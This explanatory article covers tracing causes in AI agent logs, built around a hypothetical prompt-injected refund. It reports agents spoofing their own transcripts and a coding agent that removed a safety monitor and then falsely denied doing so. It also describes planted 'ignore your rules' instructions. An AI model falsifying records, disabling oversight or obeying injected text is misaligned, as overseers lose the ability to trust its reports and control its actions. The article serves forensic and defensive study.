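# Reconstructing causal structure from an agent's logs when its reasoning is unobserved

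## An agent's run, its log and the causal questions asked of it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools, for example to look up a record, edit a file or send a message. The program usually keeps a log, or trace, of the run's messages, tool calls, arguments and results in time order. Reconstructing causal structure from a log means working out which recorded steps influenced which others and drawing the result as a graph. Developers do this to find the step that caused a failure, and security teams do it to find out how an attacker's text triggered an action. This is difficult because a log records the model's inputs and outputs but almost never the computation between them. Often it also lacks the text that the model wrote as reasoning before it acted.

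### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the program around it turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the context (all the text the model receives before its next output) keeps growing.

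A model may write out some reasoning, called its chain-of-thought, before it requests a tool. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people run and repair agents, reports that most existing agents alternate between reasoning and acting in this way, a pattern called ReAct.

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) call language models "stateless response generators" in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. In their formal version of the loop, the agent's memory is a separate store that the program updates after every tool result and uses to build the next context. Codex's requests are also stateless, so the program resends the whole conversation each time.

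### A wrongful refund in five events

In a hypothetical run, a shop's support agent refunds a customer who was not entitled to a refund. The log contains five events.

| Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | A customer message that names order 4417 and hides an instruction to issue a refund |
| 2 | An order lookup for 4417, which returns a price of 80 |
| 3 | A read of the shop's policy page, with the page's text |
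| 4 | A refund of 80 on order 4417, which returns a refund number |
| 5 | A confirmation to the customer, quoting the refund number |

Between events 3 and 4 the model wrote some reasoning, and the log does not include it.

The case resembles one in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), where a support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and refund in full. This kind of planted instruction is usually called prompt injection. None of the five events looks like a malfunction, since every call has the right form and succeeds. Wang and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they argue that conventional log monitoring, which is built to spot abnormal patterns, is a poor fit for agents.

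### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly influences the second. A structural causal model goes further and gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. For an agent's run, three equations are enough:

Aₖ = f(Cₖ, Uₖ)

Oₖ = g(Aₖ, Eₖ)

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ + Aₖ + Oₖ

Here Cₖ is the context at step k, Aₖ is the text the model produces from it, and Oₖ is what the tool returns. The model is f, and Uₖ is the randomness in its sampling. The tool is g, and Eₖ is the state of the outside world that the tool depends on, such as the order database. The plus sign means appending text. Shah's model has the same structure but adds an outcome score between 0 and 1 at the end. In this example, the score could be 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise.

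The analyst chooses how finely to divide the run into variables. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses only four: the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the feedback from the environment and the final report. *Project Ariadne* (2026) treats every written reasoning step as a separate variable, which requires a log that includes the reasoning.

Since Cₖ contains all the text before it, these equations give a graph with an arrow from every event to every later one. *CausalFlow* (2026) starts with a similar model, treating a run as a chain in which each step depends on all the steps before it. An arrow means only that the earlier text was available to the later event. It doesn't show whether a different policy page would have changed the refund.

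Answering such questions requires the idea of an intervention. The intervention do(X = x) sets the variable X to the value x from outside, leaves all the other functions unchanged, and lets everything downstream run. In the example, do(message = the same message without the hidden instruction) changes that one input and keeps the model, the tools and the order database the same. This differs from comparing logged runs. Over a thousand support conversations, refunds might follow policy reads far more often than chance would predict, simply because angry messages prompt both. Forcing the agent to open the policy page might then have no effect on refunds. The investigator can check for this because the messages are in the log, but can't do the same for a hidden common cause, which is an unrecorded variable that influences both.

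Because the model's choices are partly random, an intervention leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. A counterfactual is narrower, since it concerns what would have happened in this particular run if one thing had been different and the random draws had been the same. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model whose output gives blue as its favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. If "purple" is substituted and the model continues with new random draws, the output goes on to thank the user for asking. If the model reuses the original draws, the output goes on to describe purple as the color of lavender.

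Counterfactuals also require more information than the probabilities provide. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different sampling mechanisms can have the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. Suppose the model issues a refund with probability 0.6 when the hidden instruction is present and 0.3 when it is absent, and we treat the choice as a single draw. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes such a draw as a dart thrown at a segment of length 1, divided so that each option has a piece as long as its probability.

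If "refund" always takes the left end of the segment, then the dart landed below 0.6 in every run that ended in a refund. Half of those darts also landed below 0.3, so half of those runs would have ended in a refund without the instruction. Suppose instead that the sampler puts the most likely option first, as Aboulalaâ says such samplers do in practice. "Refund" still covers 0 to 0.6 with the instruction, but "refuse" covers 0 to 0.7 without it, so none of those runs would have ended in a refund. The probabilities are the same in both setups, and no record of messages and tool calls shows which one the model's operator used.

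### Three questions put to one graph

People want different things from a graph of a run, and they tend to draw the same arrows for all of them.

One causal question is where a piece of data came from. In the example this is fairly easy to answer. The 80 in the refund call came from the order lookup, the number 4417 came from the customer's message, and the refund number in the confirmation came from the refund tool's reply. But the 80 would have come from the order lookup in a legitimate refund too, so knowing its origin doesn't explain why there was a refund at all.

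A developer with a failed run usually wants to know which step, done differently, would have changed the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this step. A mistaken action at step t is a decisive error if the run would succeed with that action corrected, everything before t unchanged, and the later actions adjusted accordingly. If a run has several decisive errors, the definition selects the earliest. The definition is hard to apply by hand. Three experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours labeling the paper's 184 failures, and marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

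The decisive step need not be the one that supplied the data. *DeFA* (2026), a method for attributing failures, includes a run in which a web-browsing agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12. An assistant compares one ranking in the table with another at step 16, and the resulting count is output at step 19. Although the data came from step 12, both *DeFA* and the human annotators place the error at step 16.

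In the refund run, the order lookup and the policy read were reasonable, so Zhang and colleagues' definition selects event 4. It could never select event 1, because a customer's message is not an action of the agent. Shah's list of interventions is wider and includes redrawing or forcing an action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier history and swapping the model. Editing the history to remove the hidden instruction might well prevent the refund too. Both answers are sound, and the choice between them depends on what the investigator can change. The shop can retrain or restrict its agent, or filter incoming messages.

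Shah also objects to blaming the refund call at all. In his example, the agent decides on the refund one step before it makes the call, so the call only carries out that decision. His objection holds when the log includes the deciding step. The log of the run above omits that step, so event 4 has to represent both the reasoning and the call.

The remaining question is what the model computed. It may have taken the hidden sentence for an order from someone with authority, or it may have misread the policy page as permitting the refund, as it would have for any customer. Both explanations fit the same five events. Rerunning the agent without the hidden sentence would help to separate them, since the misreading should persist. But even a result that implicates the sentence would not show how the model handled it. That depends on the model's internal computation, meaning the activations, or intermediate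 numbers, by which the network turns a context into the next token.

### Why earlier computation reaches later steps only as text

An agent built on a standard language model cannot carry a plan from one step to the next without some sign of it in the text, because of how the model generates tokens. Chatzi and colleagues describe this process as a structural causal model. At each position, the network maps the text so far, S, to a probability distribution over possible next tokens, D = f_D(S). The architecture and the weights (the numbers fixed in training) completely determine the function f_D. A sampler then picks the token, T = f_T(D, U), where U is noise independent of everything else. The token is added to the text and the process repeats.

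The activations inside the network while it was producing the order lookup in event 2 influenced which tokens came out, and those tokens are in the text. When the model later produces the refund call, the text is the only input to f_D. Two histories that arrive at the same text therefore give the same distribution for the next token, even if the network's earlier activations differed. In causal terms, the full context screens off the earlier computation. Aboulalaâ states the same result for a model that can attend to at most L tokens, where the window of the last L tokens forms a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends on the past only through its present state.

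The argument still holds when providers keep some computation between requests. Bolin describes prompt caching, in which the server reuses work from an earlier call when a new prompt starts with the same text. This saves time but adds no information, because the reused values are the ones the same weights would produce again from that text.

In a standard transformer, a later position can also draw on activations from earlier positions, but the information moves only upward through the layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) observe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. This is not true of designs that pass vectors as well as text from one token to the next, such as the full-bandwidth transformers that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) discuss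 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

### What can stay unobserved

Composing the two functions gives T = f_T(f_D(S), U). This expression includes everything on the model's side of the run that determines a token, so anything an investigator is missing on that side must be part of it.

The log may omit part of the text S. Because text is the only channel between steps, reasoning at one step can affect another unseen only through this missing text. Such omissions are common. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka noted in September 2026 that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model. Codex receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version, and sends both back with the next request, so the model can use reasoning that the user's machine cannot read. The server also supplies its own system message. When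 a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the context no longer matches the log.

Almost no log records the computation inside f_D. That computation is bounded, but the bound is high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the number of elementary operations that could occur in sequence before a token appears. The limits were 4,490 for the smallest of the four Gemma 3 models they examined and 11,662 for the largest. A refund call consists of many tokens, each with its own pass through the network. By the time the model produces the amount, the name of the refund tool is already part of the text.

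A run also depends on the weights, which define f_D, and on the noise U. The weights are the same across all runs of one model version, so they cannot explain why one run ended in a refund and another with the same context did not, but they can explain why this model obeys a planted instruction that a different model would ignore. The noise accounts for differences between runs with the same context, and switching off random sampling does not remove all of it. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should always yield the most likely token, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its requests.

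The missing reasoning in the refund run is text, so the program may have kept it in the context after the refund call. If it did, the reasoning could have directly shaped the confirmation in event 5 as well as the refund in event 4. If the program dropped the reasoning after the call, it could have affected the confirmation only through the contents of the call and its result. The five logged events do not show which happened, because they do not include the last prompt the program built.

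## Recording a run so that causes can be recovered

An investigator can't explain the refund without the prompts missing from the log. Scientists who run long computations also need to know how a result came about, so they keep provenance, a record of the data and processes behind it. People who build recording tools for agents have borrowed much of these scientists' vocabulary.

### The PROV vocabulary

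Many provenance systems build on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard whose data model appears in *PROV-DM* (2013). A PROV graph has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, usually a piece of data. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that is responsible for an activity or an entity. The consortium's *PROV Primer* treats the second version of a document as a separate entity, and an AI agent's context likewise becomes a new entity each time it grows.

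The basic relations are "used" (an activity used an entity), "wasGeneratedBy" (an entity came out of an activity) and "wasDerivedFrom" (one entity came from another). The arrows run backward in time, from a result to its source. For the refund in event 4, the main statements would be these:

| PROV statement | What happened in the refund run |
|---|---|
| wasDerivedFrom(context, customer message) | The program copied the message into the context |
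| used(model call, context) | The model received the whole context |
| wasGeneratedBy(refund request, model call) | The model asked for a refund of 80 on order 4417 |
| used(refund tool run, refund request) | The refund tool ran with those arguments |
| wasGeneratedBy(refund number, refund tool run) | The tool returned a refund number |
| wasDerivedFrom(refund request, order record) | The 80 in the request came from the order lookup |

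The context has similar links to the order record, the policy page and the shop's standing instructions. The program assembles the contexts and starts the tools itself, so it can write all of these statements as it runs, except the last one in the table. The model, not the program, produced the 80 in the refund request, so someone has to infer that link by noticing that the number matches the price in the order record. In PROV, a derivation doesn't follow automatically from a use and a generation, so someone has to assert it.

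The missing reasoning can also have a node, recorded as generated by the same model call, with its content marked as unavailable. Without that node, the graph would look complete when it isn't.

### Adding prompts and model calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, which has no special node types for prompts or language models, by adding them. A model invocation is an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The model has its own node, which holds its name, provider and settings such as temperature. A tool execution is another activity, and the PROV relation "wasInformedBy" connects it to the model invocations it relied on.

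Their software records these things by wrapping the agent's code. A developer adds one line above a tool's definition, and the software then saves the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A similar wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response along with the settings. In the refund run, this would have captured the missing prompt that came before the refund. It could not have captured a system message added on the provider's server, or reasoning that the provider withholds. The software records only a name and an identifier for the agent itself. The data model can store each tool's version, but the software doesn't fill it in yet.

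Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow that imitates one being developed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a simulation predicts the effects of several control options, a scoring routine rates the options, and GPT-4o chooses one, taking its earlier choices into account. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can query the graph for the exact prompt and response, then follow the links back to the sensor data. The paper demonstrates such queries but doesn't measure how often they lead to the real cause.

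One of the example queries traces how a decision influenced later work. Each decision uses the one before it, so the query follows the chain to the print's last layer, which can be thousands of layers later. A bad choice for layer 2 would therefore count as an influence on every later choice, including any the model would have made anyway.

### Dependency explosion

Security analysts had the same difficulty with operating-system provenance. Provenance systems log the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to read a file, start another program or send data over the network. After a break-in, an analyst can start from a suspicious file, find the process that wrote it, look up what that process had read, and continue backward to the attacker's entry point.

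Long-running programs make causes hard to trace. A web browser that has been open all day may have read from hundreds of sites and saved dozens of files. The operating system's log records the reads and writes but not which input ended up in which output. To avoid missing a cause, the analyst has to link each saved file to everything the browser had read up to that moment. After the trail has passed through a few such programs, most of the machine's activity looks like a possible cause, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

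A language model call is very similar, since it reads its whole context to write one output. If every event has an arrow to every later one, a run of n events has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, which is 10 for the refund run and 19,900 for a coding session of 200 events. Tracing the arrows back from the refund leads to the hidden instruction, but just as directly to the policy page, the tool descriptions and the shop's greeting text.

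Research on operating-system provenance addressed this problem by splitting a process into smaller units. Many long-running programs run a loop that accepts and handles one request at a time, so each pass through the loop can count as a unit. An output then depends only on the inputs of its own unit and on any earlier units whose data that unit read from memory. For a server that handles thousands of unrelated requests, this can reduce the possible sources of a file from thousands to a handful. But the method has to detect those links through memory, and each one it misses leaves a real dependency out of the graph.

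An agent's run is already divided into model calls, but treating each call as a separate unit helps very little because every call rereads the accumulated text. Splitting worked for servers because their requests were separate. To get the same benefit, a developer has to give parts of the job separate contexts. For example, the shop could have a second model call approve refunds after seeing only the order record and the policy page. The hidden instruction could then affect the approval only through the order number that the customer supplied, though it could still affect the main agent's decision to ask for a refund.

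### How far each link can be trusted

A provenance graph mixes links that the software recorded with links that somebody judged to be there. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, labels each link by its origin:

- **Instrumented:** the software emitted the link while the agent ran, so anyone can reproduce it from the log.
- **Inferred:** a person or a model assigned the link afterward.
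- **Declared:** the agent reported the link itself, for instance by citing a source.
- **Derived:** someone computed the link from the rest of the graph.

The survey ranks declared links as the weakest. If the shop's agent had written "as our policy allows" in its confirmation, that would be a declared link from the policy page to the refund, but the page might still have had no effect on the refund.

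Wang, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish use from dependence. A step uses a document if the document is among its inputs, and depends on it if a different document would have changed the step. The software can record use directly, but dependence has to be inferred, either by rerunning the agent with that input altered or by tracking how information flows through the system, unless the program itself starts the step in response to an event. For example, the refund tool ran because a refund request arrived, and the program's code guarantees that link. The survey's scheme gives each node a timestamp but does not treat time order as a relation, so it adds no arrow just because one step came after another.

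A complete record of the text each call received is most helpful for ruling causes out, because a call cannot depend directly on text it never received. If the policy page had never entered the context, an investigator could rule it out as a direct cause without a rerun. Identifying a cause among the texts that did enter requires more than this record, and methods differ in their rules for drawing causal arrows from those texts.

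The survey's other label describes how a trace is protected. A trace may be only logged, tamper-evident (later changes can be detected), or attested (a trusted party or device certifies it). The descriptions of the provenance and monitoring systems it reviewed, including PROV-AGENT, don't mention either of the two stronger kinds of protection.

Agents have already falsified their own records. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Roughly 7% contained some spoofing, all of it on a small scale. The agents made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the entries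 were false from the moment they were written. A recorder has to observe the tool from outside the part of the system the agent controls.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both debugging and blocking unsafe actions, and that none of the benchmarks in their catalog tests the whole chain from inputs to outcome. They built their collection by following citations from fifteen starting works, without a second independent coder, so these gaps describe that collection rather than the entire field.

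### What to keep, and what its absence prevents

Companies often keep the wrong records for this purpose. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a practitioner's essay, describes an investigation in which the network and access logs survive, but nobody kept the prompt context, the retrieved documents or the state of the program that coordinated the agent. Each of the following records supports a particular inference:

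| Record | What an investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact context of each model call | Rule out a text as a direct cause, or restore the step for a rerun |
| Tool schemas: names, descriptions and argument formats | Tell the effect of a message from the effect of a tool's description |
| Model version | Attribute a different result on a rerun to the edited input and not to a changed model |
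| Sampling settings | Estimate how likely the action was in the original conditions |
| Memory reads and writes | Trace an influence to an earlier session |
| Context compaction: what the program shortened, when, and into what | Know whether an early event was still in the context in its original words |
| Tool results and the outside state behind them | Rerun the agent against the same world |

The tool schemas are easy to overlook because they never change during a run. Suppose the refund tool's description reads "use this whenever a customer reports a problem". That sentence could have caused the refund without the hidden instruction, and the five logged events would look the same.

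An agent's memory can hide the cause of an action. Another planted message might have led the agent to save the note "this customer has been approved for refunds" a week earlier, in a different conversation. If the log shows neither the write nor the later read, the refund appears to originate in this week's conversation.

Recording the exact context need not take much space. Until compaction, the program needs to store only what it adds to each prompt. After compaction, it has to save the full text that replaced the earlier context. If it keeps only the original messages, an investigator will draw causal arrows from text that was no longer in the model's context.

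The developer cannot obtain some of these records. *From a Bug to a Behavior Rate* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, lists several joint causes of a bad output, including the model checkpoint in use at the time and the batch of requests that the server processed together. According to the post, half of the variables are on the provider's machines, where the developer has no logs. Even a model's name may not identify its version, since a provider can change the weights behind a name.

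A single rerun is therefore poor evidence. tianpan.co's *The Incident Ticket With No Repro Steps* (2026) warns developers not to be relieved when the agent behaves on a second try, because they have only lost the ability to study the failure. If the agent issues the wrongful refund in 30% of runs, five reruns will all be clean about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), even if nothing has changed.

### Raw, summarized and encrypted reasoning

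Whether the log can include the text between events 3 and 4 depends largely on who runs the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can read its reasoning as ordinary output. *MiniMax M3*, the hosting company Runware's page for one such model, shows the model's raw reasoning before its answer.

OpenAI gives developers less. Codex, for example, receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy. OpenAI itself examines the readable original. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, the company reviews reasoning and actions while agents work and can stop a conversation. A flag from this system means only that the agent's actions need review.

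Outside investigators can get better access by agreement. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises and read the raw reasoning in the transcripts. Their private report to the company quoted more than a hundred snippets of that reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the published version, which paraphrases some of the others. Readers outside the company therefore can't check all of the evidence themselves.

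Even full access to a model's reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

A summary is a different variable from the reasoning it summarizes. When the model produced the refund request, its context included the reasoning it had just written. The summary is a separate text made from that reasoning, so the causal structure is:

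reasoning → refund request

reasoning → summary

Changing the summary would not have changed the refund. The summary and the refund tend to agree because both come from the reasoning, so an analyst who substitutes the summary for the reasoning is treating an effect as a cause. The summary can also leave out the part of the reasoning that mattered. Suppose the model wrote "the message says a manager approved this, so the 30-day limit does not apply", and the summary reads "checked the refund policy and processed the request". The summary is accurate but omits the influence of the customer's message.

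A summary can still become a cause later in the run if the program puts it into the next context, where the model may read it when it writes the confirmation. Codex also sends the encrypted copy back to the server, so the log on the user's machine doesn't show which of the two the server turns into text for the model.

The encrypted copy is more useful than the summary for restoring a run. It represents the actual reasoning, and a program that has kept it can send it back unchanged, as long as the provider still accepts it. But it is useless for explaining a run, because an investigator cannot read it and so cannot remove one sentence to see what changes.

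### What investigators ask for

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how well people can audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. According to Taylor's summary, the report advises developers to keep logs that are sufficient to reproduce a model's worrying behavior as well as to investigate it. Taylor also names logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of research. The report calls chain-of-thought the most informative signal currently available. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, unlike the refund call.

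Reproducing an agent's behavior takes more than a transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks developers to retain activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools, so that investigators can test competing hypotheses about a cause. Investigators also need to act quickly, because logs expire and models change. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, recommends spending the first six hours securing the logs, the model versions and the full sequence of prompts and outputs, before anyone settles on an explanation.

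Good records may still not be enough. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a coding agent had removed a safety monitor while moving a program to a new setup, and then falsely told the user that it hadn't (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes the sequence. Another agent had told the coding agent never to disable the monitor. When the coding agent passed the job to a subagent, it softened this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. The coding agent and its subagent then took this wording as permission to drop the monitor.

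OpenAI could therefore see the messages, the edit and the point at which the agent considered whether monitoring should stay on, but it still had no "satisfying explanation". The softened wording may have caused the removal, in which case a clearer instruction would have prevented it. Or a tendency in the model to evade monitoring may have produced both the softened wording and the removal. The recorded sequence fits either account. To distinguish them, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, resample the agents' actions from the same point, and probe the models' internal activations.

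## Drawing dependencies between the steps of one run

A complete record shows what text each step received but not which parts of it the step used. To draw a graph, an investigator lists the run's events, links them in the order they ran, and adds a second set of links for what each step took from earlier ones. Listing and ordering the events is mechanical, but adding the second set of links requires a rule for deciding when one step has used another's output, and different rules give different graphs of the same run.

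### Two layers of edges

Four execution edges connect the five events of the refund run. Each edge links a step to the one that followed it or that it handed control to. The edges lead from the message to the order lookup, then to the policy read, the refund and the confirmation. A program can extract them directly from the log. When several agents share a job, it can also extract each handoff from one agent to another.

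A dependency edge says that a step used something an earlier step produced. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) keeps execution edges and dependency edges as separate layers on the same events. Its example is a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in order, and the execution edges are the same as if the price had not changed. A dependency edge from the price to the confirmation shows the investigator what to check. Software engineers have drawn dependency graphs of programs since the 1980s, but they can work from code that names the variables each line reads, and an agent's log contains nothing equivalent.

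Some graphs mix the layers. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which measures how similarly models use tools, links a call to the one before it if the call has no dependency edge of its own. In the refund run, the policy read takes nothing from the order lookup, so it would get an edge from the lookup only because it came next. Anyone who ignores the edge's type could mistake it for a dependency.

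### Rules for matching one step to another

Most rules for dependency edges look for something that two steps have in common, such as a piece of text or a file.

The simplest method compares text. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, draw an edge between two tool calls if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's result reappear in the later call's arguments. This rule can detect a reused order number such as 4417, but a bare 80 is too short. It also compares field names, so it can accidentally link two calls that share only the name "order_id". When Sun and Kazakov instead accepted only complete identifiers in fields meant for them, this stricter rule dropped 102 of 414 edges, the ones they considered most likely to be accidental.

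In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) draw an edge between two steps only when they share a web address, file path, file name, hash or long random identifier, and only if the match is unique. Such strings rarely coincide by chance, but the rule excludes ordinary values such as prices. Wang, Ju and colleagues say that an edge records the reuse of text, not a causal link.

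For coding and web-browsing runs, Zhao instead links each access to a file or page to the most recent earlier access to the same one. This misses influence that passes from one file or page to another. If an agent reads an error log and then edits a source file, the method draws no edge from the read to the edit, even if the error was the only reason for the edit.

For one set of customer-service runs, Zhao links every consequential database change to all the database reads before it, because the log doesn't record which reads the agent used. This gives an upper bound on the dependencies between reads and writes, but it also adds many false edges.

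| Rule | Result for the refund call | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim substring | Misses a bare 80; matches 4417 if the order record repeats it | Accidental matches; misses short or reworded values |
| Unique identifier | Finds nothing, since 80 and 4417 are ordinary numbers | Misses most everyday values |
| Latest access to the same resource | Links it to the lookup, if both count as accesses to order 4417 | Misses influence from other resources |
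| Every earlier read | Links it to the lookup and, if the policy page counts as a read, to that too | Adds reads that made no difference |

The substring and identifier rules look for sources among tool results, so neither could draw an edge from the customer's message. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations with tools, also allows a value to come from an earlier user message. Someone investigating a planted instruction needs a rule that includes at least those messages. A rule that searches only call arguments will also miss targets elsewhere, such as the refund number in a confirmation if the agent sends it as ordinary text instead of through a tool.

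### Choosing among several possible sources

A value often appears in more than one earlier step. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns repeated agent runs into fixed programs. A wrong dependency in such a program could lead to a wrong action, so *TraceCompiler* draws an edge from one call to another only after ruling out every other origin of the value, including the user's words, the standing instructions, the tool's default settings and all the other earlier calls. If another origin remains possible, it marks the edge as "suspected".

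The rule prevents a common mistake. If an agent passes the same text to three analysis tools in turn, simple matching would make each tool appear to depend on the one before it, although the text came from the user each time. *When Agents Look the Same* uses a language model to apply a similar test. The model rejects a match if the value was already available before the supposed source ran, or if the value could match by chance, such as a date, a status code or a short number.

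In the refund run, the price of 80 came from the order lookup if neither the message nor the policy page also mentions 80. The order number appears in the message and probably in the order record too, so El Yadouni and Li's rule would mark it as suspected. The number originally came from the customer either way, but which copy the agent used in the refund call matters for predicting the effect of a change. If the lookup had returned a different order's record, the agent might have refunded that order or the one in the message, and the log can't show which.

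El Yadouni and Li tested several rules for choosing a source on 3,350 computer-generated travel dialogues. The correct plans are executable code, so they show which call produced each value. Precision is the share of a rule's edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the 15,775 correct edges that the rule finds.

| Source the rule selects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier call | 0.231 | 0.998 |
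| The call directly before | 0.584 | 0.908 |
| The most recent call that could have produced the value | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| The only call that could have produced the value | 1.000 | 0.071 |

Most of the accuracy in the third row comes from choosing the most recent candidate. On average, about eight earlier calls could have produced a value, and choosing among them at random reduced precision to 0.403. Choosing the most recent call may not work as well on other logs. In one set of payment runs, the agent used a password it had read nine calls earlier.

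The dialogues were also unusually easy in one respect, because the researchers had replaced each variable with a unique token, so a shared token almost always meant a real dependency. The test therefore measured how well a rule picks the source, but not how often chance matches, such as a repeated 80, would mislead it. El Yadouni and Li also had a language model apply the full rule, including its exclusion of other origins, to a sample of 250 edges. It got 248 right, but they ran it only once and did not record which model they used.

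### Observed, declared and inferred edges

Because these rules differ so much in reliability, Zhao grades each dependency edge by how the investigator knows about it. An edge is observed if the log shows the access or match behind it, declared if added logging reports a read or write that the ordinary log leaves out, and inferred if the investigator assumes it under a stated rule.

The terms overlap awkwardly with those of the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*. There, a declared link is one that the agent itself reports, and a link that someone finds afterward by matching values is inferred. Zhao would call the matched link observed. In Zhao's scheme the refund run has these edges:

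| Edge | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Message → order lookup | The lookup uses 4417, which had appeared only in the message | Observed |
| Order lookup → refund | The refund repeats the price of 80 | Observed |
| Refund → confirmation | The confirmation repeats the refund number | Observed |
| Message → refund, through the order number | The refund uses 4417, but the order record may contain it too | Observed match, uncertain source |
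| Message → refund, through the hidden instruction | None in the text of the call | Inferred, if drawn at all |
| Policy page → refund | None in the text of the call | Inferred, if drawn at all |

None of these edges is declared, because the shop added no extra logging. If the refund tool had logged that it checked the order record before paying, the edge from that record to the tool's action would be declared.

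A high grade doesn't make an edge causal. Zhao writes that an observed edge records "shared access to a resource, not proven reliance". The grade also doesn't indicate which matching rule produced the edge, so Zhao recommends naming the rule alongside any result. Zhao never mixes grades within one graph in the experiments, which use the graphs to predict failed runs.

In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype of the same name that keeps similar distinctions but builds its graph from an ordinary log, without the wrappers that PROV-AGENT needs. The graph has nodes for tool calls and the data they use and produce. The program first extracts names, paths, addresses and identifiers from each result, and draws an edge wherever a later call refers to one of them. It then collects weaker candidates for edges, such as shared search terms or table columns. Finally, a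 language model proposes changes to the draft graph, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and respect time order. A user can see whether each edge came from an exact match, a weaker similarity or the model.

Wu and colleagues show the result on a physics calculation. The graph shows that several independent quantities feed into one constant, which two later calculations reuse. This structure is hard to see in the chronological log. To measure accuracy, they have so far marked 234 correct edges by hand in ten runs, and the full evaluation is still under way.

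### Why full history adds nothing to the step count

An investigator who distrusts matching could instead make the full-history assumption that every step used every earlier step. This brings back dependency explosion, with n(n − 1)/2 edges, or 10 for the refund run. The longest chain has n − 1 edges, or four. The graph's shape depends only on n, so a five-step run that ended in a legitimate refund would have the same ten edges.

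The assumption still gives a useful list of candidates. If the record is complete, the ten edges include every direct dependency among the logged events, and the matching rules narrow the list. Zhao measures how much remains by dividing the number of edges in a graph by n(n − 1)/2, the number of candidate edges among n events. The three clear matches in the refund run, out of ten candidates, give 0.3. In Zhao's six collections of longer runs with observed edges, the typical value was between 0.001 and 0.018.

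A graph can have a low ratio without containing new information. Linking each step only to the one before it gives n − 1 edges and a ratio of 2/n, which is 0.01 for a run of 200 steps. That is well within the range of the observed graphs, but this graph too depends only on the number of steps.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

Matching finds the sources of the refund's details but not the reason for the refund. The refund call contains only an order number and an amount, so it may include no text from the hidden instruction or the policy page. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that lookups of tool documentation inform the agent's next call, but their compiler discards them because no later call copies a value from them. This makes sense for a fixed program, which no longer needs the documentation. In the refund investigation, the same reasoning would remove the policy page, and with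 it the possibility that the agent misread the policy.

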